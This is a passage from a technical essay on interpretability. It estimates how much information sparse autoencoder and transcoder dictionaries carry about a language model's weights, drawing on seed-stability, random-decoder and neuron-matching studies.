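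*ZipServ* (2026) measured the entropy of the exponent at 2.57 to 2.74 bits in models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, which brings the total to about 10.6 bits per weight. The ranges in *NeuralZip* (2026) add up to 10.7 to 11.3 bits. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) uses 11 to 12 bits as an illustration for the same format.

The compressors save space because the weights are mostly of similar size, so these figures don't mean that each weight holds 10.6 bits of learned content. *LCT* (2026), another compression study, gives the entropy of random numbers from a standard bell curve, stored in the same format, as 10.46 bits. A freshly initialized model that has learned nothing would need about as much space as a trained one, and so would the decoder full of random directions, for anyone without its seed.

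These estimates treat each number separately, so they would miss patterns that span several weights. *NeuralZip* looked for such patterns by encoding exponents in groups of four, which lowered entropy by 0.016 to 0.429 bits per exponent. Most of the 10.6 bits remain, although this test could miss longer patterns.

To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style transformers on random token sequences, which offer nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. They enlarged the datasets until the models could store no more. The models held an average of 3.51 bits per parameter when trained in BF16 and 3.83 bits in a 32-bit format, so doubling the size of the file added only 9 percent to what the model held.

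Measured capacity depends heavily on the task and the training. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li earlier found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) had transformers memorize random labels.

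| Source | What the bits represent | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| *ZipServ* | exact storage of trained weights | about 10.6 |
| *LCT* | exact storage of random numbers | 10.46 |
| Morris and colleagues | random sequences, 32-bit training | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues | random sequences, 16-bit training | 3.51 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, as given in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | invented facts | about 2 |
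| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | random sequences, adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | at least 2.00 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |

The storage figures matter to someone who wants an exact copy of the weights. At 10.6 bits per weight, a Gemma 2 2B block takes about 103 megabytes, so a 680-megabyte SAE has room for several copies. The memorization figures describe how much weights retain about their training data. Multiplying them by the size of an SAE wouldn't give the amount of information it holds about a language model, because these experiments pushed networks to memorize as much as possible, while an SAE only has to reconstruct activations from a few directions at a time.

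Finzi and colleagues warn that the size of a network's stored weights can greatly overstate the information in them, and propose encoding the training process instead. A dictionary's file size can overstate its information in the same way. Someone who already has the language model, the texts, the training code and the seed can recreate a dictionary of any size by running the code again, provided the hardware gives repeatable results. For that person, the dictionary's description length is close to zero, even if an outsider could learn a lot about the model from it.

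### Description length as a test of autoencoders

Researchers also use description length to choose between SAEs. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, the active latents and their strengths. If k of M latents are active and each strength takes B bits, a token costs at most about

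$$k\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

For an SAE with 25,000 latents on GPT-2 small, of which 65 are active, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. (The SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, capturing 93 percent of the variance, so the comparison favors it somewhat.)

At the other extreme, they consider a dictionary with a separate direction for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that one latent is always enough. They calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token. This appears to be an error, since the formula gives about 2,006, and multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them gives 13,993. The corrected figure is still higher than the SAE's, but lower than the number of bits needed to send the activation directly. Such a dictionary is impractical because of its size, which the figure per token does not include.

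For an ordinary SAE, leaving out the dictionary hardly matters. The GPT-2 decoder has 19 million numbers. At 16 bits each, spread over a billion tokens, they add only 0.3 bits per token to the 1,405.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) explicitly include the dictionary in their count of bits. They add the bits for choosing the active latents, for the latents' strengths, for the remaining error, and for the dictionary, with the dictionary's bits divided by the number of tokens. They used this total to compare SAEs with dictionaries whose directions switch on in small groups, both applied to the vision model DINOv3. Groups of two to four directions generally gave the shortest descriptions, but they caution that the differences near the best size are small and trust only the general trend.

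These scores measure how compactly a dictionary describes activations. They contain no term for the weights, and the method works just as well on data that no language model produced. Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs directly on images of handwritten digits. Wide SAEs with few active latents learned directions that looked like whole digits from the dataset, much like a decoder full of stored activations. SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its directions looked like pen strokes.

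## How much of a dictionary reappears when it is trained again

Researchers can find out how much of a dictionary comes from the random seed by training it again with a different one. Whatever the seed contributes isn't information about the model. The formula for mutual information makes this exact when the weights and the dictionary trade places:

$$I(W;D) = H(D) - H(D \mid W)$$

H(D | W) is the entropy that remains in the dictionary once the weights are known. If the texts and the training procedure are fixed, that entropy can come only from the random seed.

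Suppose D₁ and D₂ are two dictionaries trained on the same model with independent seeds. Anything they have in common beyond the fixed texts and procedure must come from the model, so

$$I(D_1;D_2) \le I(W;D_1)$$

Directions that reappear in a second run are therefore evidence of information about the model, but they set only a lower limit on how much either dictionary contains. The true amount could be much higher. In the case of the decoder full of stored activations, if the seed determined which texts were recorded out of billions, two such decoders would have almost no directions in common, yet every column in both would record how the model responds to some text. So a direction that doesn't reappear may be noise or another fact about the model.

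### Deciding whether two directions match

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one run has no special connection to latent 5 in the next. Researchers pair them up by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The usual threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. This is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries to test whether matches could arise by chance. The rotation preserved the angles between its features but destroyed any correspondence with the other dictionary, and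 no matches above 0.7 remained.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the latents of two dictionaries one to one so that the average similarity is as high as possible, once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder directions. They count a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Other researchers use a looser rule. They compare only decoder directions and accept the nearest one in the other dictionary, even if several latents have the same nearest neighbor. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both kinds of count, along with the average cosine of the best matches, which needs no threshold.

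### Thirty percent and seventy-five percent

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 percent of the latents were shared between two seeds. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP of Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the figure was 42 percent. They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia MLP, and about 35 percent of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these had a recognizable meaning, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

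Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, with 16,384 latents each. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of them. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. By this definition 52 percent were stable and 10 percent unstable. (Another table in the paper gives 45 and 8 percent for what appears to be the same setup.)

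| Source | Model and site | Latents | What must match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | about 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% shared by two runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | decoder | 75% average reappearance |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, residual stream | 8,192 | decoder | 64% found in all three runs |

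The 30 and 75 percent figures measure nearly the same thing, because an average reappearance of 75 percent means that a typical pair of runs shares 75 percent of its latents. The one-to-one pairing hardly matters, since Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches when they tried it. But requiring the encoder to match as well can only lower the count, and the two experiments also differ in model, site and dictionary size.

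Dictionary size probably explains some of the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the number of latents grows, and their Llama SAEs have eight times as many as the GPT-2 ones. But the effect varies a lot between models. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents barely changed the stable share at layer 7 of GPT-2, but it raised the unstable share from 6 to 47 percent at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. A larger language model doesn't guarantee less overlap. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 48 percent of 65,536 latents were stable and only 2 percent unstable.

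Longer training makes the dictionary more stable, but only up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setup, the unstable share fell early in training and leveled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. Stability also depends on the number of active latents. Lim and colleagues found 64 percent of the dictionary in all three of their runs with 64 active latents, but only 3.4 percent with 256. Most latents never activated in the runs with 256, but even among those that did, only about 16 percent were stable. The model's width is only 512, so allowing 256 active latents does little to make the SAE learn recurring directions.

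Stability also depends heavily on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, that ReLU SAEs, which penalize the summed strength of the latents, are more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest ones. On GPT-2, with slightly over 60 active latents in each SAE, 81 percent of the ReLU latents were stable, against 52 percent of the TopK latents. The ReLU SAE reconstructed 83 percent of the variance, and the TopK SAE 89 percent.

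Some seed dependence thus comes from the training method rather than the activations. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) traced part of it to the encoder, which has to select the right latents in a single step. The toy autoencoder with three latents missed the point (3, −1) for this reason. Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with an optimization that finds the best combination of latents for each activation separately. Matched directions from different seeds then had an average cosine of 0.84, about 18 percent higher than the average for six kinds of SAE but only 2 percent higher than the best of them. All four models tested were small, and two were vision models.

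Interpretability researchers want dictionaries to be consistent across training runs because this makes their findings repeatable. But a dictionary that depends less on the random seed can reveal more about the model, which is a drawback for a developer worried about leakage.

All of these overlap figures may somewhat overstate how much the model alone determines. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same text order in every run, which Lim and colleagues warn probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Paulo and Belrose also learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in that suite started from the same seed, so similarities between the directions in two of them may be partly due to the shared seed.

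### What the stable and unstable latents do

Stable latents account for most of the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by switching off latents from each group. Unstable latents activate less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction far more, and it also harmed the language model's predictions more when they put the damaged reconstruction back into the model.

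Automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents tend to mention spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable latents more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Lim and colleagues also checked whether matched latents behave alike. The strengths of a latent and its match in another run had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the latent had almost no correlation with the second-nearest direction in that run.

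Unstable latents still have some structure. Together, their directions occupy fewer dimensions than those of an equally large set of stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this by effective rank, which counts dimensions according to how evenly the directions use them. The effective rank was about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for the unstable latents and about 620 for the stable ones. The main dimensions that the unstable latents used in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs, even though the individual directions didn't match.

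They reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true directions could point anywhere, while another 20 all lay in a single plane. SAEs found the first 80 in nearly every run. The plane also reappeared, but the individual directions SAEs learned within it did so only about a quarter of the time. With so many directions crowded into two dimensions, many different sets of directions can describe the data about equally well, and the set an SAE learns depends on the seed.

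A reproducible subspace gives information about the model that matching at 0.7 misses completely, and it may be enough for some calculations about weights. It is much less informative than a full set of reproducible directions would be, particularly when it covers 60 percent of the available dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that the artificial example shows one way unstable latents can arise, and that there may be others.

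### Replacing learned directions with random ones

Retraining shows how much of a dictionary repeats, but not how much the SAE needs it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 73,728 latents, so SAEs of that size do exist, though not in Gemma Scope. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

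- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but only while its cosine with its random starting direction stays at or above 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions are random and never change, while its thresholds and the decoder still learn.

The next table gives their results for JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent. In these SAEs, about 160 latents are active at a time. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. The probing score measures how well the single most useful latent identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The editing score measures how well changing latents alters one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

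| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder, random directions that follow the activation covariance | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The soft-frozen SAEs were also almost as easy to interpret as the trained ones. A language model wrote a description of each of 200 latents, and another copy used the description to predict which passages would activate the latent. BatchTopK is an SAE type that sets the number of active latents over a whole batch of tokens. Its predictions were right 88 percent of the time for the soft-frozen version and 90 percent for the trained one, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

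A uniformly random decoder can still explain 46 percent of the variance because the encoder learns which of the 73,728 directions to combine. The best single direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given activation, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the activation's squared length, but a well-chosen combination of 160 directions can account for much more. In this setup, the learned information about the model is mostly in the encoder matrix, so exporting the frozen decoder alone would be harmless, unlike exporting the whole SAE.

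Comparing the two kinds of random direction shows how much the covariance of the activations contributes. The covariance is a simple summary of how strongly the activations vary along each direction. For a width of 2,304, it has about 2.7 million distinct numbers, or 1.6 percent as many as the decoder. Drawing the random directions to follow the covariance raised explained variance from 0.457 to 0.578, closing 31 percent of the gap to the fully trained SAE. In the other comparisons, at two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, it closed between 24 and 33 percent of the gap, excluding one run that failed to train. It did not consistently improve probing or editing.

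A good part of training's effect on the decoder could come from the covariance alone, but most of it couldn't. Trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than the restricted versions in all 30 of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons. Drawing directions according to the covariance also weakens a model's secrecy, because anyone with 73,728 of them could estimate the covariance's shape.

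The soft-frozen result is harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a randomly placed true feature has practically no chance of lying within the region that any soft-frozen direction can reach, and take this as evidence that good scores don't require meaningful directions. That is a fair criticism of the scores, but it doesn't mean that a soft-frozen decoder holds little information. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start has the form

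$$w = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,v$$

where s is the random start and v is a direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose v, which makes up 36 percent of the squared length. Someone with the seed could regenerate s, subtract it and recover v. Matching would miss this information, because if two runs learned the same v from unrelated starts, the cosine between their directions would be only 0.36.

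Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may also keep their directions close to where they started. In one SAE they trained, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions had hardly moved. Stable latents, however, must have moved a long way, because their directions end up close together in nearly every run even though the starting directions in different runs are almost at right angles to one another. Gerasimov and colleagues found many such latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

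Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true directions are known. They built activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct sparsity and number of latents. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all from among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent, and it recovered almost all of the directions when they were equally common.

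Choi and colleagues got near-perfect recovery in 16 artificial settings with their per-activation optimization, so the task is possible. Ordinary SAEs did well in these settings with small dictionaries but badly with large ones. Across the settings, dictionaries that agreed more between seeds tended to be closer to the ground truth, with a correlation of 0.90.

Whether a direction is a true feature matters a great deal for interpretability but less for leakage, because even a direction that isn't a true feature depends on something other than the seed if it appears in every run.

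### Bits in a direction that reappears

A match at cosine 0.7 can be converted into an approximate number of bits. In d dimensions, the directions within an angle θ of a given one form a cap on the surface of a sphere. That surface has d − 1 dimensions, and the cap's share of it is roughly (sin θ) multiplied by itself d − 1 times. Someone who starts out thinking that all directions are equally likely, and then learns that the right one lies in this cap, gains about

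$$b \approx (d-1)\,\log_2\frac{1}{\sin\theta}$$

bits. For a cosine of 0.7, sin θ is √(1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.714, which gives 0.486 bits per dimension. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, that makes 767 × 0.486, or about 370 bits. (A more exact formula for the cap adds 6 bits, and picking the best match out of 16,384 latents takes away 14.)

Storing the same direction at 32-bit precision takes 768 × 32 = 24,576 bits, so the match accounts for 1.5 percent of them. That is about half a bit per entry, which isn't enough to determine the signs. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 typically have the same sign in only about three quarters of their entries.

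| Cosine of the match | Bits in 768 dimensions | Bits in 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 480 |
| 0.7 | 370 | 1,120 |
| 0.9 | 920 | 2,760 |
| 0.99 | 2,170 | 6,510 |

For a whole GPT-2 dictionary, matching 75 percent of 16,384 latents at 370 bits each gives about 4.5 million bits, or roughly 0.6 megabytes out of a 50-megabyte decoder. A block of GPT-2 has about 7.1 million weights, which would need 75 million bits at the 10.6 bits per weight measured in newer models. If all the information in the matches is about weights, it amounts to about 6 percent of one block. None of these estimates appear in the seed studies, and they depend on several assumptions.

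The most important assumption is the uniform prior, which treats all directions as equally likely. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so someone who already knows the covariance can guess better and learns less from a match. One rough correction is to replace 768 with the effective rank of the stable latents, about 620, which lowers the figure to 300 bits. Multiplying by the number of latents also assumes that their directions are unrelated. Lim and colleagues found that stable latents tend to sit close to other latents in the same dictionary, so knowing one direction makes its neighbors easier to guess, and the total is probably too high for this reason too.

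Other assumptions make the estimate too low. It treats every match as having a cosine of exactly 0.7, though many are closer. It also measures how much one noisy run reveals about another, rather than about the model. If two runs scatter independently around a common direction that the model determines, and their cosine with each other is 0.7, each has a cosine of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 with the common direction. A cosine of 0.84 corresponds to about 670 bits, compared with 370 for 0.7. The estimate also assigns zero bits to unmatched latents, even though they span a reproducible subspace.

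The calculation also attributes to the model everything the runs share, including the texts and their order. A latent for "so as to" may reappear simply because the phrase occurs in the training texts, and a different language model might well yield a similar latent. To that extent, the 370 bits describe the texts or how language models generally represent them, and provide little information about this model's particular weights.

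## Whether decoder directions encode weights or activation geometry

A direction that reappears in every training run doesn't come from the random seed, but it could still describe either of two things. The two positions can be stated as follows:

- **The weight thesis.** Each decoder direction matches a vector in the model's weights, such as one column of a matrix, apart from its sign and length, or else it lies in a small subspace that one weight matrix determines. Reading the dictionary then amounts to reading weights.
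- **The geometry thesis.** The weights affect the dictionary only through the distribution of activations at the site. Two models with the same distribution there give the same dictionary (for the same seed), however much their weights differ.

An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations learns from nothing else, so its decoder directions encode activation geometry. They can also encode weights. If the activations cluster along the columns of a weight matrix, an SAE that describes them well will learn those columns as decoder directions. This can be true of some latents and not others, and the proportion has to be measured.

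### Weights before and after the site

Replacing the last 13 blocks of Gemma 2 2B with random numbers would make the model produce nonsense, but an SAE trained at layer 12 would be exactly the same, because activations there don't depend on later blocks. The embedding is the only set of weights used both before and after that layer, since Gemma 2 reuses it as the output matrix.

Downstream weights may still be partly predictable from the dictionary. Because all the blocks are trained together, later ones learn to use the directions that earlier ones write. Someone who had studied many similar models might therefore guess something about block 20 from a dictionary at layer 12. But the guess would rest on how models usually develop, since SAE training gives the dictionary no direct information about block 20.

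The dictionary doesn't show how a direction affects the rest of the model. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) distinguishes comparing latents by their decoder directions, by the inputs that activate them, and by their effects on the model's output. For small changes, the third comparison is the cosine between Jd₁ and Jd₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the decoder directions and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of changes in each output per unit change in each activation. J depends on the downstream weights. For instance, the directions (0.9, 0.436) and (0.9, −0.436) have a cosine of 0.62, but their effects are exact opposites if the first coordinate doesn't affect the output.

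McDougall and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE that do depend on downstream weights. The first is the small group that they tuned on the model's predictions, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

MSE is the reconstruction error. KL measures how much the model's predicted token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. The factor α puts the two terms on the same scale, so β sets their relative importance.

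A standard approximation shows how the downstream weights get in. For a small reconstruction error e,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} J^{\top} F J\, e$$

where F depends only on the predicted probabilities. The plain squared error treats all directions alike, while this term penalizes errors heavily along directions that the later blocks use and hardly at all along those they ignore. The dictionary therefore adapts to an average of JᵀFJ over many tokens.

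Training an SAE to preserve the model's predictions can change its dictionary considerably. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, worried that ordinary SAEs may learn more about the dataset than about the network's computation. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with the KL term and a sparsity penalty but no reconstruction term. At layer 6, such an SAE needed 27.5 active latents per token, compared with 69.4 for an ordinary SAE that disturbed the predictions by about the same amount. The ordinary SAE evidently devoted many of its latents to parts of the activation that the later blocks barely use. Depending on the downstream weights didn't make the directions more reproducible, though, as Braun and colleagues found that the features of these SAEs were not robust across random seeds.

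The SAEs for the chat-tuned Gemma 3 models are the second exception. McDougall and colleagues trained them on the models' own responses to users' prompts. Every token in a response depends on all the weights, including the output matrix, so the downstream weights help determine which texts the SAE is trained on. This probably reveals little about those weights, because anyone who can chat with the model can get the same responses, and the SAE still receives only the upstream activations that they produce.

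### Different weights with the same activations

A layer small enough to work out by hand shows how much an SAE can miss, even about the weights upstream of it. The layer is an MLP with two neurons and a stream of width 2. Each neuron computes the dot product of the input with its reading vector, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and adds its writing vector, multiplied by that value, to the layer's output. The table gives three versions of the layer.

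| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 reads | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Neuron 1 writes | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Neuron 2 reads | (1, −1) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Neuron 2 writes | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Output for (2, 1) | (9, 2) | (9, 2) | (3, 6) |
| Output for (2, −1) | (3, 6) | (3, 6) | (9, 2) |

For the input (2, 1), the first neuron of layer A has the value 2 + 1 = 3 and contributes (9, 0). The second has the value 2 − 1 = 1 and contributes (0, 2).

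Layer B differs from layer A by two symmetries: its neurons are in a different order, and one neuron has a reading vector three times as long and a writing vector a third as long. Both layers give the same output for every input, so no dictionary at any site outside the layer's own neurons could reveal which one the model uses.

Layer C computes a different function from A and B, but if the two inputs are equally common, it produces the same two outputs equally often. An SAE on the MLP's output receives only these outputs, not the inputs that produced them, so it can't distinguish C from A either. This leaves much more about the weights undetermined than the symmetries do. An SAE on the residual stream would do better because the stream retains the input. The stream holds (11, 3) and (5, 5) after layer A, but (5, 7) and (11, 1) after layer C.

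Real blocks have the same symmetries. In a gated MLP, each neuron's value is proportional to the output of one of its two reading vectors, so multiplying that vector by any nonzero number and dividing the writing vector by the same number changes nothing. The attention part allows larger changes. A head's values pass through W_V and then W_O, and for any invertible matrix A,

$$W_O W_V = (W_O A^{-1})(A W_V)$$

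The head can therefore have completely different numbers in both matrices and still add the same vectors to the stream. W_Q and W_K can also change together without changing the mixing proportions, although models that encode word order by rotating the queries and keys, such as Gemma and Llama, allow fewer of these changes.

In a block of Gemma 2 2B, these continuous changes have about 272,000 dimensions, equal to 0.35 percent of the block's parameter count. Nearly all of them come from the matrix A, because the four sets of values each have width 256, and 4 × 256² is 262,144. Someone copying the model wouldn't need to recover this information, just as they wouldn't need the order of the neurons. But because of these changes, no SAE on the residual stream can reveal the individual entries of W_V or W_O.

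SAEs at the attention site are different because that site lies between W_V and W_O. Changing A changes the activations there, and if A is a rotation, the best dictionary rotates with it. An attention SAE's dictionary therefore depends partly on the head's choice of internal coordinates, which doesn't affect the rest of the model.

### Where directions can match weights

An SAE can still learn a direction that matches a weight vector, and this is plausible in three cases. The next table shows what a perfect match would reveal in each case and how closely random directions would match. All its figures are calculated from the models' dimensions.

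| What the dictionary might match | Disclosed by a perfect match | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| A token's embedding, GPT-2 small | 767 of 768 numbers | cosine of about 0.04 with a given token |
| The writing vector of an MLP neuron, Gemma 3 4B | 2,559 of 2,560 numbers | best cosine of about 0.08 among 10,240 neurons |
| The space an attention head writes to, GPT-2 small | 45,056 of 49,152 numbers | 8.3 percent of a direction's squared length |

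In the first two rows, the missing number is the vector's length, because decoder directions have length one. For a neuron in a gated MLP, the missing length doesn't matter, because the rescaling symmetry makes it arbitrary.

Chance levels have to allow for the number of candidates. The best cosine between a random direction and n random vectors in d dimensions is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

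so a larger set of weights makes a good match more likely by accident. Uniformly random directions are also too easy a baseline, because activations and weights both favor some directions over others. Drawing random directions that follow the activation covariance, as Korznikov and colleagues did for their frozen decoders, would be a fairer comparison. So would pairing each latent with a weight vector that belongs to a different latent.

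A high cosine shows only that two vectors point the same way. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high cosine between latents in different layers doesn't show that they are active on the same tokens or that one causes the other. The same is true of a latent and a neuron, so a good test also compares when they are active.

Before the first block, the residual stream holds only the token's embedding, plus a position vector in some models. An SAE trained there has a finite set of vectors to reconstruct, and it can do this efficiently by giving each common token its own latent. That latent's decoder direction then points approximately along the token's embedding minus the decoder bias b_dec.

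Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined 3.9 million latents in public SAEs for six models. Using only the activations, they selected latents that respond overwhelmingly to one complete word and its variants. These latents had an average cosine of 0.67 with the embedding of their word, while the other latents averaged 0.39 with the embedding of the token that activated them most.

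A cosine of 0.39 is far above the chance level for uniformly random directions. This may be because some of these latents also respond partly to single tokens, or because the embeddings share a common component that raises every cosine. In either case, the relevant comparison is between 0.67 and 0.39. A cosine of 0.67 accounts for 45 percent of an embedding's squared length, so the latent gives a recognizable but poor copy of the embedding.

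Such latents are also rare. Cho and colleagues found 364 across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, 91 percent of them in layer 0, where attention has not yet mixed information between tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 vocabulary entries, so these latents cover less than 1 percent of the embedding. Looser criteria that also count word fragments raised the total to 7,171. The earliest residual-stream SAEs in the Gemma Scope suites come after the first block, so they describe embeddings together with whatever that block has added.

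To use a match, an outsider would need to know which token belongs to which latent. This is usually obvious from the texts that activate the latent. A feature visualizer like the one OpenAI published for GPT-4 would therefore reveal more alongside the dictionary than on its own.

An MLP's output is a sum of its neurons' writing vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. If a neuron is strongly active on only a few tokens, its writing vector is the kind of recurring direction that an SAE is trained to find.

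In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared SAE latents with neurons' writing vectors at the output of one MLP, in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They trained two SAEs with 262,144 latents that differed only in their seed. A latent matched a neuron if its encoder and decoder directions both had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.5 with that neuron's writing vector. About 11,500 latents (4.39 percent) matched a neuron. These latents were active much more often than the rest and accounted for 19.2 percent of all latent activity.

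With a chance level of about 0.08, this is strong evidence that some directions come from weight columns. It is equally clear that most don't, at least at a cosine threshold of 0.5, which is lenient because a cosine of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of a vector's squared length.

Of the latents that matched neurons, 83.4 percent reappeared in the second SAE, compared with 1.2 percent of the others. Of all the latents that reappeared, 76.1 percent matched a neuron. This suggests a way to find weight columns without access to the weights, by training or obtaining two dictionaries with different seeds and keeping only the directions that both contain. At this site, about three quarters of those directions would be approximate columns of the MLP's last matrix.

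It is unclear whether this works elsewhere. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested SAEs at only one layer, and their transcoder results vary with the training method. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents for the same MLP, 21,000 latents reappeared with a second seed and 14,000 matched neurons. In a transcoder of the same size that learned a threshold for each latent, 67,000 reappeared but only 13,000 matched neurons. Most of the reproducible directions in the second transcoder must therefore have another source, which Shabalin and Piotrowski do not identify.

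Matches to neurons are more common in transcoders, which learn to imitate the MLP. In their widest-ranging test, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared TopK transcoders of different sizes with the 10,240 neurons of the same Gemma layer:

| Latents in the transcoder | Neurons with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | Neurons with a decoder cosine of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 78.3% | 55.9% |
| 65,000 | 86.7% | 71.5% |
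| 128,000 | 89.9% | 78.1% |
| 256,000 | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| 1 million | 93.0% | 84.6% |

A transcoder with 256,000 latents thus contains a close copy of the writing vector of most neurons in the layer. By the formula for the bits in a match, a cosine of 0.9 in 2,560 dimensions gives about 3,070 bits. Matches for 86 percent of the neurons total about 27 million bits, or a tenth of the 278 million needed to specify the matrix at 10.6 bits per weight. Increasing the transcoder to a million latents reveals no more of the neurons.

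A transcoder's encoder can reveal reading vectors too. A neuron in a gated MLP has two of them, and Shabalin and Piotrowski show that when the neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to their sum or their difference, depending on the sign of its value. They often found one latent for each sign. The two reading vectors are nearly at right angles, so adding the two latents' encoder directions would estimate one reading vector, and subtracting them would estimate the other. This calculation doesn't appear in their paper, and noise in the matches would carry over to the estimates. The method wouldn't work for an SAE on the MLP's output, because its encoder doesn't receive the MLP's input.

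In the transcoders Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, the latents that match neurons reflect the MLP's weights, but the other latents reveal much less about the layer. They compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's, treating each matrix as one long vector. The whole transcoder had a cosine of about 0.3 with the MLP. The latents that matched neurons reached about 0.3 by themselves, while the others reached only about 0.05. In TopK transcoders, the encoder directions of those others also stayed fairly close to their random initialization, with a median cosine of 0.48, whereas the latents that matched neurons ended up almost at right angles to their starting directions.

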